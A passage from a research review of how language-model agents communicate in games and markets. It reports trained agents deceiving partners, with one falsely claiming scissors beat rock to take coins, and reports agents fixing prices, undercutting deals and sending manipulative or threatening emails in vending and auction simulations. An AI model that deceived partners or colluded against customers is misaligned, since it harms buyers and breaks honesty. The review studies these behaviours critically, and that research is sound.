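Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other, lost little to selfish agents, and took some advantage of partners that always cooperated. They averaged 41.6 across eight training runs, but two of those runs ended in greedy play, so the other six must have averaged about 46. The method also failed in all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, whose output became malformed, though the researchers hadn't adjusted the settings for that model. Instructing an untrained model to reciprocate worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in Trust-and-Split.

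Selfish training did produce lies when the partner was easy to deceive. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen agent on its own payoff against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model run with low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the agent began to exploit GPT-OSS. In some exchanges, the agent had scissors and GPT-OSS had rock. The agent falsely claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS accepted this. GPT-OSS could have checked the claim against the rules, but it used its reasoning for arithmetic instead. The same deception worked on GPT-5 nano in a single training run.

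A new selfish agent trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate because that was the most profitable response. A selfish reward can therefore lead to honest, useful messages if the partner makes exploitation unprofitable.

Learning to influence a partner's learning can also harm the partner. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) used another partner-aware method, ShapeLLM, in repeated games. Agents using it steered their learning partners towards cooperation in some games and exploited them in others.

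### Will other agents understand them?

Agents that learn to communicate well with their training partners may become harder for everyone else to understand. In one of Cao and colleagues' experiments, a prosocial agent trained with ten others, five of them prosocial. It developed a useful code with the prosocial ones, but different pairs used the symbols in almost unrelated ways.

Language models can diverge from each other as well. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studied models trained with rewards that a program can check, such as a game's payoffs. When the tasks were new to the models, this training made their language drift further than learning from examples did. Models that started out identical and trained on the same task also became less intelligible to each other if their training runs used different random seeds. The tasks were reasoning problems rather than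 negotiations, but separately trained negotiators could also have trouble understanding each other.

Developers can penalise a model for drifting from its original language. Piche and colleagues and Miceli-Barone and colleagues both used a small penalty of this kind, but in Piche and colleagues' failed runs the language still drifted, and the models often stopped following the required format. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* proves that training can't limit this drift without also limiting the reward the model can expect to earn.

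## Who pays when talking agents cooperate with each other?

When sellers cooperate, their customers usually pay for it. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each $10 to supply. Five buyers want one unit each and value it at $20, $18, $16, $14 and $12. If the sellers compete, each undercuts the other until the price is about $10. If they agree on $16, the price that maximizes their combined profit, two buyers drop out.

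| | Price $10 | Price $16 |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 5 | 3 |
| Sellers' profit | $0 | $18 |
| Buyers' surplus (value minus price paid) | $30 | $6 |
| Total surplus | $30 | $24 |

The agreement brings the sellers $18 and costs the buyers $24. The $6 difference is the value of two sales that no longer happen. Efficiency rises from zero to 100 percent if an experimenter counts only the sellers, but falls from 100 to 80 percent if the experimenter also counts the buyers.

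High prices don't always reduce the total gain from trade. If all five buyers valued the product at $20, the same agreement would only move $30 from buyers to sellers.

An agreement like this isn't binding, and each seller has a reason to break it. At $16, the sellers earn $9 each on average. A seller who drops to $15.99 while the other stays at $16 makes all three sales and earns $17.97. The sellers are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, but one in which buyers gain when cooperation fails.

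In a 2026 test by Andon Labs, a company that has AI models run simulated vending businesses, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed for a simulated year and could email each other. Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, writes that the models were all buying drinks at $1.50 and that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol charged $2.14. Opus 5 still finished with the highest average balance, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

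### Prices with and without messages

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a pricing game with three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit and paying the same wholesale price of 10. When the agents had a private channel, one warned in round 1 that a price war would hurt everyone's margins, and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When they had no direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board, and Anthropic also counts this as collusion.

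Anthropic gives no prices or profits for either version, so we can't tell how much more customers paid when the agents could talk. Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion, because sellers of identical goods would also charge the same price under full competition. The channel clearly added an explicit agreement, which matters legally. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) points out that antitrust law treats an agreement between competitors to coordinate as a violation even if they never carry it out.

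*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) measured prices with and without messages. Five buyers and five sellers, all running on GPT-4.1, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. In one version, the sellers could write to each other every round. Two further versions kept the messages. One added an overseer that looked for collusion, and the other added a warning from the "CEO" that sellers with poor margins would be decommissioned.

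| Version | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Trades (estimate) | Buyers' total gain (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 | $977 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 | $406 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 | $804 |
| Messages and CEO's warning | $96.26 | $378 | 23 | $87 |

(The last two columns are rough. They come from dividing total profit by the average profit per trade.)

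Most of the harm came from trades that didn't happen, each of which would have created $20 of value. By these estimates, the agents captured 53 percent of the available value when the sellers were silent and 29 percent when they could write to each other. The buyers lost more than half their gain, and the sellers lost about a quarter of theirs. Talk seems to have helped the sellers hold out for prices that buyers often refused.

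These differences could be due to chance, since there were only ten sessions of each version and the 95 percent intervals overlap for both price and profit. There is stronger evidence that sellers with a channel planned more coordination and asked for higher, increasingly similar prices. They also turned more of those high asking prices into profit towards the end, so a longer auction might have favoured them. With equal numbers of identical buyers and sellers, any price between $80 and $100 would balance supply and demand, so a price slightly above $90 is not in itself a sign of collusion, although Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price.

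The CEO's warning raised the average price by $5.74, about twice as much as the message channel did. The overseer brought the price back down to roughly the level without messages. But once it detected clear collusion, it also limited sellers to a few characters per message, so the effect of monitoring is hard to separate from the effect of that limit. When sellers faced both the overseer and the warning, the price stayed at $96.16.

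Letting sellers talk doesn't always lead to high prices. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had three sellers with a cost of 10 post prices and broadcast free-text messages for ten rounds, with the cheapest seller winning each round. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices kept rising or stayed at 15 or more. That happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, none of five when the prompt advised sellers to value long-term returns, and three of five when it also gave them a patient personality. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance, and the experiment had no version without messages for comparison.

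Models also differ in how readily they propose fixing prices. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, three buyers and three sellers could chat during an auction. OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the 13 models it judged, read the logs and found strong evidence of illegal coordination in 75 percent of Grok 4's games and 19 percent of Grok 3 Beta's. When sellers couldn't write to each other, some instead arranged matching bids and asks with a particular buyer, which shut out rival sellers. The study doesn't report how chat affected prices.

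Price-fixing was a small part of what the vending agents wrote. Li and colleagues analysed 2,583 emails between competing businesses run by 13 models and classified 12.6 percent as false, manipulative, threatening or collusive. About a fifth of those, or roughly 2.6 percent of all emails, involved collusion. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to a competitor that they both charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes five runs of the same simulation in which only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

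### High prices without messages

Agents can keep prices high without communicating. In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language-model agents repeatedly set prices in a market where they could see each other's past prices but couldn't exchange messages. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts that prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts tested, and sometimes above the level a monopolist would choose. Neither prompt mentioned collusion, but one pointed out that a lower price can increase sales, and prices were lower under that one. Agrawal and colleagues report that prices in this study were 30 to 40 percent above competitive levels.

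Later experiments gave more varied results. Tran and Yu ran the same kind of market eight times with GPT-5.2. Each unit cost $1 to make, the competitive price was $1.47 (above cost because the two firms' products differed), and the monopoly price was about $1.93. In two sessions, prices settled at around $1.81 and $1.87, and the firms earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. In another session, prices settled so far above the monopoly price that the firms earned less than they would have by competing. Average profit across the eight sessions was not reliably above the competitive level.

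Tran and Yu also forced one firm to cut its price by 10 percent and watched how the other responded. GPT-5.2 matched the full cut, so the firm that cut first could win extra customers for only one period. Agents told to consider only the current period's profit charged almost exactly the competitive price. A forward-looking model can therefore discourage undercutting without an agreement.

Small changes in the set-up can prevent high prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports prices near the monopoly level in some configurations and at the competitive level in others. Agents seemed to have more trouble coordinating when they saw rivals' prices and a summary of past prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices below the competitive level and almost down to cost. But Huang and colleagues found that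 such instructions were often not enough in their experiments, so a firm can't assume that an instruction in a prompt will protect its customers.

Silent agents sometimes charge high prices, so a study without a silent version can't show that talk caused them. Agents can also talk about working together and still compete. Tran and Yu added messages to a market in which two traders both know what an asset is worth. The traders would earn the most together if each traded less, because large orders move the price against them. When they had a reason to trade, 84 percent of the messages from Qwen3-8B, a small model, proposed acting together, but 54 percent proposed trading more and only 10 percent proposed trading less. The agents traded much more aggressively than two competing traders should, and none threatened to punish a partner for trading too much.

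Communication can also hurt customers without raising the average price. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) analyses firms that each know something different about demand. If they share this information, no firm is worse off and average prices don't change, but customers lose because prices follow demand more closely. Suppose a shop has 10 customers on a quiet day and 30 on a busy one, and each buys one item. If the shop charges $12 on both days, customers pay $480 in total. If it charges $10 on the quiet day and $14 on the busy one, the average of the two prices is still $12, but customers pay $520. An experiment that compared only average prices would miss this harm.

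### Fair to each other

Agents can harm outsiders by being fair to one another. In April 2026, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro play a Cournot game, in which players choose quantities instead of prices. The agents couldn't send messages. In a game with two agents, each chose a quantity x and earned

x × (15 − total quantity).

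Both agents started at the equilibrium quantity of 5, which earned them 25 each. In round 2, one agent cut its quantity to 4. The other followed, and by round 5 both had settled on 3.75, which earned them about 28 each. In their written reasoning, the agents relied heavily on fairness. Each assumed the other was in the same position and moved towards equal quantities. When the experimenters made one player exceed its share, the other retaliated, then forgave it once it cut back.

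Yao and colleagues call this outcome the social optimum, but they count only the players' payoffs. The same formula describes two producers with no costs who sell at a price of 15 minus their total output. In that market, the agents' restraint would raise the price from 5 to 7.50. Their combined profit would rise from 50 to about 56, while customers' surplus would fall from 50 to about 28. The sum of profit and surplus would fall from 100 to 84. The agents' prompts mentioned no customers, so the agents had no reason to consider them when reasoning about fairness.

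In a second game, two agents bid for shares of a network's capacity, and each received a share in proportion to its bid. If both bid 0.5, each gets half the capacity and a net gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but gains 0.9. The agents' combined gain rises by 0.8, and the network operator's revenue falls by the same amount. This result is weaker evidence of spontaneous cooperation, because the prompt explained the benefit of low bids and told the agents to signal cooperation and punish high bidders.

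The cooperation was fragile. When one agent valued the good much more than the other, both went back to pursuing their own interests. In larger groups, agents behaved erratically if they could see only the total of everyone's choices, even though the total was all they needed to calculate their payoffs.

### When talk prevents waste

Agents can use the same kind of channel to avoid waste without necessarily harming anyone outside the group. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of agents drew on a limited supply, and a round failed if they took more than was available. When their interests conflicted most, pairs that could talk first stayed within the supply in 69.5 percent of rounds, compared with 21.8 percent for silent pairs. Talking raised their joint efficiency from 18.0 to 63.2 percent, a much larger effect than it had on prices in any of the auctions of Agrawal and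 colleagues.

Anthropic describes an extreme case of what can happen when agents can't coordinate. Agents managing jobs for a system with limited capacity flooded it with requests, some as often as 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum could let agents agree on rules for such a system, but says this would depend on their instructions and willingness to cooperate. Competing businesses can also save money legitimately by talking. Li and colleagues class emails about pooling orders to meet a supplier's minimum as harmless, but proposals to fix retail prices as collusion.

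Cooperation can reduce waste while harming an outsider. Huang and colleagues had three agents, A, B and C, queue for a single processor with 20 cheap hours available. Each job had a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage, and an agent that finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In the original order, all three would finish the first stage, but only two cheap hours would remain, so none could afford the second. When these favours were free, A tended to move C ahead of B, and C returned the favour. A and C finished their jobs, but B, which had been next in line, did not.

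## Do AI agents respond to talk as people do?

In the most direct test so far, talk made people far more cooperative towards an AI agent but barely changed the agent's opening moves, which were nearly always cooperative anyway. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 180 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2, knowing it was an AI, and another 54 play against each other. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 points and mutual defection 17, while a lone defector got 37 and the partner nothing. Each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, and points from one randomly chosen game were worth 8 pence each.

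| Partner | Chat | Participants cooperated | Both players cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | none | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | before each game | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | before every round | 85% | 83% |
| another person | before every round | about 77% | 69% |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 98 percent of silent games, so talk could hardly raise that rate. People did so in only 50 to 65 percent of silent games, compared with 85 to 93 percent when they could chat every round. When cooperation broke down in a silent game, the person had almost always defected first. One chat was enough to reassure people that GPT-5.2 would cooperate, as it would have done without talk.

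GPT-5.2 seems to have been more forgiving of defections when it could talk. Anwar and Georgalos report that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. These figures combine messages from people and GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 wrote most of them. When players could chat every round, people made only about 14 threats. The 50 percent figure is based on 108 threats, so at least 94 must have come from GPT-5.2. In silent games, by contrast, GPT-5.2 punished almost every defection.

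The results don't show that people prefer an AI partner. The 8-point gap in cooperation was no longer statistically detectable in the last three games, and people had less time to chat with each other (40 seconds, in which they typically wrote two words) than with GPT-5.2 (two minutes). In this experiment, people also never played each other without chat, so it can't show whether talking helps more with a human partner or an AI one.

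*People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models* (Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov) likewise found that people cooperated more with a model when they could communicate. In the one-shot games of *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024), people could exchange messages with models told to be fair, selfish or altruistic. People usually cooperate less with machines than with each other, and only the fair models overcame this reluctance.

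### A talking algorithm from 2018

Before modern language models, *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) presented an algorithm that used cheap talk with people. The researchers first compared 25 algorithms for repeated games. The best, S++, chooses among several ready-made strategies. It estimates the average payoff it can achieve, spends a few rounds following a strategy that could reach that level, and then adjusts the estimate towards what it earned.

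Crandall and colleagues then gave S++ a fixed set of phrases and called the result S#. S# tells its partner the plan behind the strategy it is following. When its partner proposes a plan, S# first looks for a strategy that fits the proposal. In the final study, 66 volunteers played the prisoner's dilemma and two other games with each other and with S#, without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. Talk doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both when two people played each other and when a person played S#.

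Two copies of S# cooperated as often without talk as the other pairs did with it, and talk made them even more reliable. They did better than people partly because many people stopped cooperating even when cooperation was working, and some broke verbal commitments. S# usually did what it announced because its messages came from its plan. A language model has no built-in link between its messages and its moves.

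Crandall and colleagues compared pairs of people, pairs of machines, and mixed pairs, each with and without talk. Nobody seems to have run the same full comparison with language models. It would show whether talk affects them as much as it affects people.

### People and agents in bargaining games

In the three main bargaining comparisons, people and AI agents play the same games, but none measures how people respond to free text.

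In GLEE, Shapira and colleagues recruited 3,405 people through Amazon's marketplace for online tasks. They all played against Gemini 1.5 Flash, some with free text and some without. The table compares the people's earnings with those of the 13 models, after adjusting for the games and opponents each faced. Zero represents the adjusted earnings of Gemini 1.5 Flash in the same role.

| Role | People | Lowest to highest model |
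|---|---|---|
| Splitting a sum, first to offer | +6.6 | −6.9 to +1.4 |
| Splitting a sum, second to offer | −17.1 | −1.5 to +2.6 |
| Haggling, seller | −26.6 | 0 to +4.0 |
| Haggling, buyer | −14.5 | 0 to +5.3 |
| Persuasion, seller | +20.5 | −0.1 to +6.3 |
| Persuasion, buyer | +54.8 | 0 to +28.3 |

People did better than every model in three roles and worse than every model in the other three. Shapira and colleagues attribute the difference between the first two rows to anchoring by the opening offer. When a model made the first offer to a person, the correlation between that offer and the model's final payoff was 0.63. When a person made the first offer to a model, the correlation was 0.18. But the same pattern would appear if people just accepted the first offer, because that offer would then determine the payoff.

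These results may depend as much on the opponent as on people, since everyone played against the same small model. The participants earned an average of 66 cents each, and the researchers excluded 27 percent of those who started because they failed attention checks. The data would allow a small test of how text affects people, but the researchers don't report one. They aimed for 50 games of each main bargaining or haggling set-up and 25 of each version that differed in one setting.

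*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a trading game without free text. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everyone, while the value of each other colour differs between players and is private. Suppose blue chips are worth 20 cents to you and 90 cents to me. If you give me ten blue chips for ten green ones, you gain $3 and I gain $4. If you ask for only five green chips, you gain 50 cents and I gain $6.50. The total gain is $7 in both cases, so you can't tell from it which of us gave more away.

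With three colours, groups of people captured 59 percent of the possible gains and groups of GPT-4o agents captured 62 percent. People tended to offer about as many chips as they requested. The GPT-4o agents often gave more than they asked for, and other agents readily accepted, but early trades left some of them without the chips they needed for better trades later. Agents programmed to infer the other players' values from accepted and rejected offers did best, capturing 74 to 80 percent across the versions of the game. They asked for more than they gave, and the other players often refused. Qian and colleagues never mixed people and agents in a group, so they couldn't test whether people would exploit the generous models.

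In PieArena, Zhu and colleagues collected 167 negotiations with business-school students, 23 between two students and 144 between a student and GPT-5. Both sides could always write freely, so the study can't show how writing affected the results. In a property sale, GPT-5 took 60 percent of the gain from the deal. The student was always the seller, so the roles could account for part of this gap. In a job negotiation covering several issues, where the researchers assigned roles at random, students took 54 percent. That small advantage could be due to chance, even though the students had just received coaching for this kind of negotiation.

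In a similar job negotiation, pairs of students achieved 87 percent of the maximum joint gain, compared with 96 percent for two copies of GPT-5 and 80 percent for two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Leading models can therefore create as much value as trained people when both can write messages. The models might do nearly as well if they could only exchange offers, as the strongest models did in Liang and Xu's simpler negotiations.

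### Do the human explanations carry over?

If guilt explains why people keep promises, they should keep them more often when their partner is counting on it. An experimenter could test this in AI agents by holding the promise fixed and varying how confident the partner is that the agent will keep it, or by switching partners after the promise, as Vanberg did with people. Even if the agents made the same choices as people, that would not show that they felt anything. Nobody seems to have run either test on AI agents.

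*From Apology to Action* comes closest to isolating guilt. The experimenters set the outcome of the previous round and let each agent decide whether to apologise. In one version, an agent could also pay compensation before both players chose their next moves. Guilt could lead an agent to pay, but so could a selfish wish to avoid retaliation. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) measures how much a model gives back when another player entrusts it with money. A model could give money back out of fairness alone, so this measure doesn't isolate guilt either.

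A test of social distance would let agents chat about an unrelated topic before they learned about the game, as the Namibian villagers did. It would also need a control group that read a similar amount of text that didn't come from a partner, because random numbers alone changed cooperation in Buscemi and colleagues' experiments. Nobody seems to have run this test either. Lorè and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences, but they did so in the middle of games, where the sentences looked like strange replies rather than friendly conversation.

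Some evidence suggests that an AI agent's tone affects whether people cooperate with it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, analysed 1,260 rounds of a game similar to the prisoner's dilemma, in which 42 Chinese students played against GPT-4o agents with different personalities. The students cooperated in 72 percent of rounds with the agreeable agent and 56 percent with the extraverted one. But the personalities also changed the agents' moves, so tone may not explain the difference.

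The same study is the best available evidence on whether models can detect cooperative partners. Zhang and colleagues asked eight open models to predict each student's next move from earlier moves in the game, with and without the conversation just before that move. When a student had announced a move, the models were right 73 percent of the time without the conversation and 74 percent with it.

That small change combines a large gain and a large loss. Reading the conversation raised the models' accuracy from 76 to 95 percent when students kept their word, but lowered it from 65 to 17 percent when they broke it. The models believed almost any announcement. They did better when the prompt listed what the student had said and then done in each earlier round. With that record, the predicted chance that students would follow through on a move they had announced but not yet made in that game fell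 from 69 to 40 percent, which was the actual rate.

People also misjudge whether others will keep their promises. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Houser in which human observers overestimated how often others would keep promises and couldn't tell which ones they would break. They also cite a study in which GPT-5 predicted people's choices from messages better than human forecasters did, but predicted defection much less accurately than cooperation.

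To respond to talk as people do, an agent must both predict whether its partner will cooperate and act on that prediction. Experimenters could test both, as He and colleagues did with people, by mixing cooperative and selfish AI agents and asking each one, before it moves, how likely its partner is to cooperate. Experiments that pair identical agents can't test whether an agent can tell cooperative partners from selfish ones, because every partner is the same type.

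Of the ways talk affects how people play, coordinating on a plan has the clearest parallel in AI agents. In Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, one word from each agent was enough for them to coordinate, though the prompts also helped. Anwar and Georgalos counted 580 explicit plans in pre-game chats, about four-fifths of them written by GPT-5.2. The speaker's next move matched the plan about 95 percent of the time.

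Models can struggle to coordinate without messages. *Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, found that models did well in games like the prisoner's dilemma but poorly in games that required coordination. A shared language doesn't fully solve this, because models can disagree about whether an announcement is binding, as they seemed to in the games of Shi and colleagues.

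### Why effect sizes are hard to compare

Balliet's estimates for people are in standard deviations, which can mislead when comparing populations that vary by different amounts. Suppose talk raises cooperation by 20 percentage points in two populations. If individual rates have a standard deviation of 40 points in the first and 10 in the second, the effects are 0.5 and 2 standard deviations. Copies of one model with the same prompt often vary little, so the same change in behaviour can look much larger among them than among people.

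Copies of a model are also not independent participants. Across the four models tested by Lorè and colleagues, the rise in cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from about 10 to 47 points and averaged about 24. If those four were a random sample of models, the 95 percent margin of error for the average effect across all models would be about 28 points either way. Running more games with the same four would barely narrow that margin, because the extra games would measure more precisely how those models respond to those prompts but would show very little about other models.

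AI agents and people also differ in how much they cooperate without talk. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), most models cooperated more than people, especially when partners kept changing. People cooperated more when they kept the same partner, while the models cooperated slightly less. A model that already cooperates in nearly every round without talk can't cooperate much more with it, even if it understands messages perfectly.

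Another problem is that the stakes differ. A person who keeps a costly promise gives up money, but a model usually gives up only points described in a prompt, and how much those points matter depends on the instructions. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* found that the size of the stakes and the language of the prompt affected models' strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Homo-Silicus* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2024) repeated a human experiment on stakes with ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4.0 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as subjects, and concluded that the models weren't yet good imitators of people.

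Even a close match with human results could be misleading, because models' training data includes reports of the experiments. A model might cooperate after a promise because it was trained on text saying that people do so. Leaving out a game's name helps, but a model may still recognise the payoffs. Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing a new game and recording the models' choices before people play it, so that the models have no human results to imitate.
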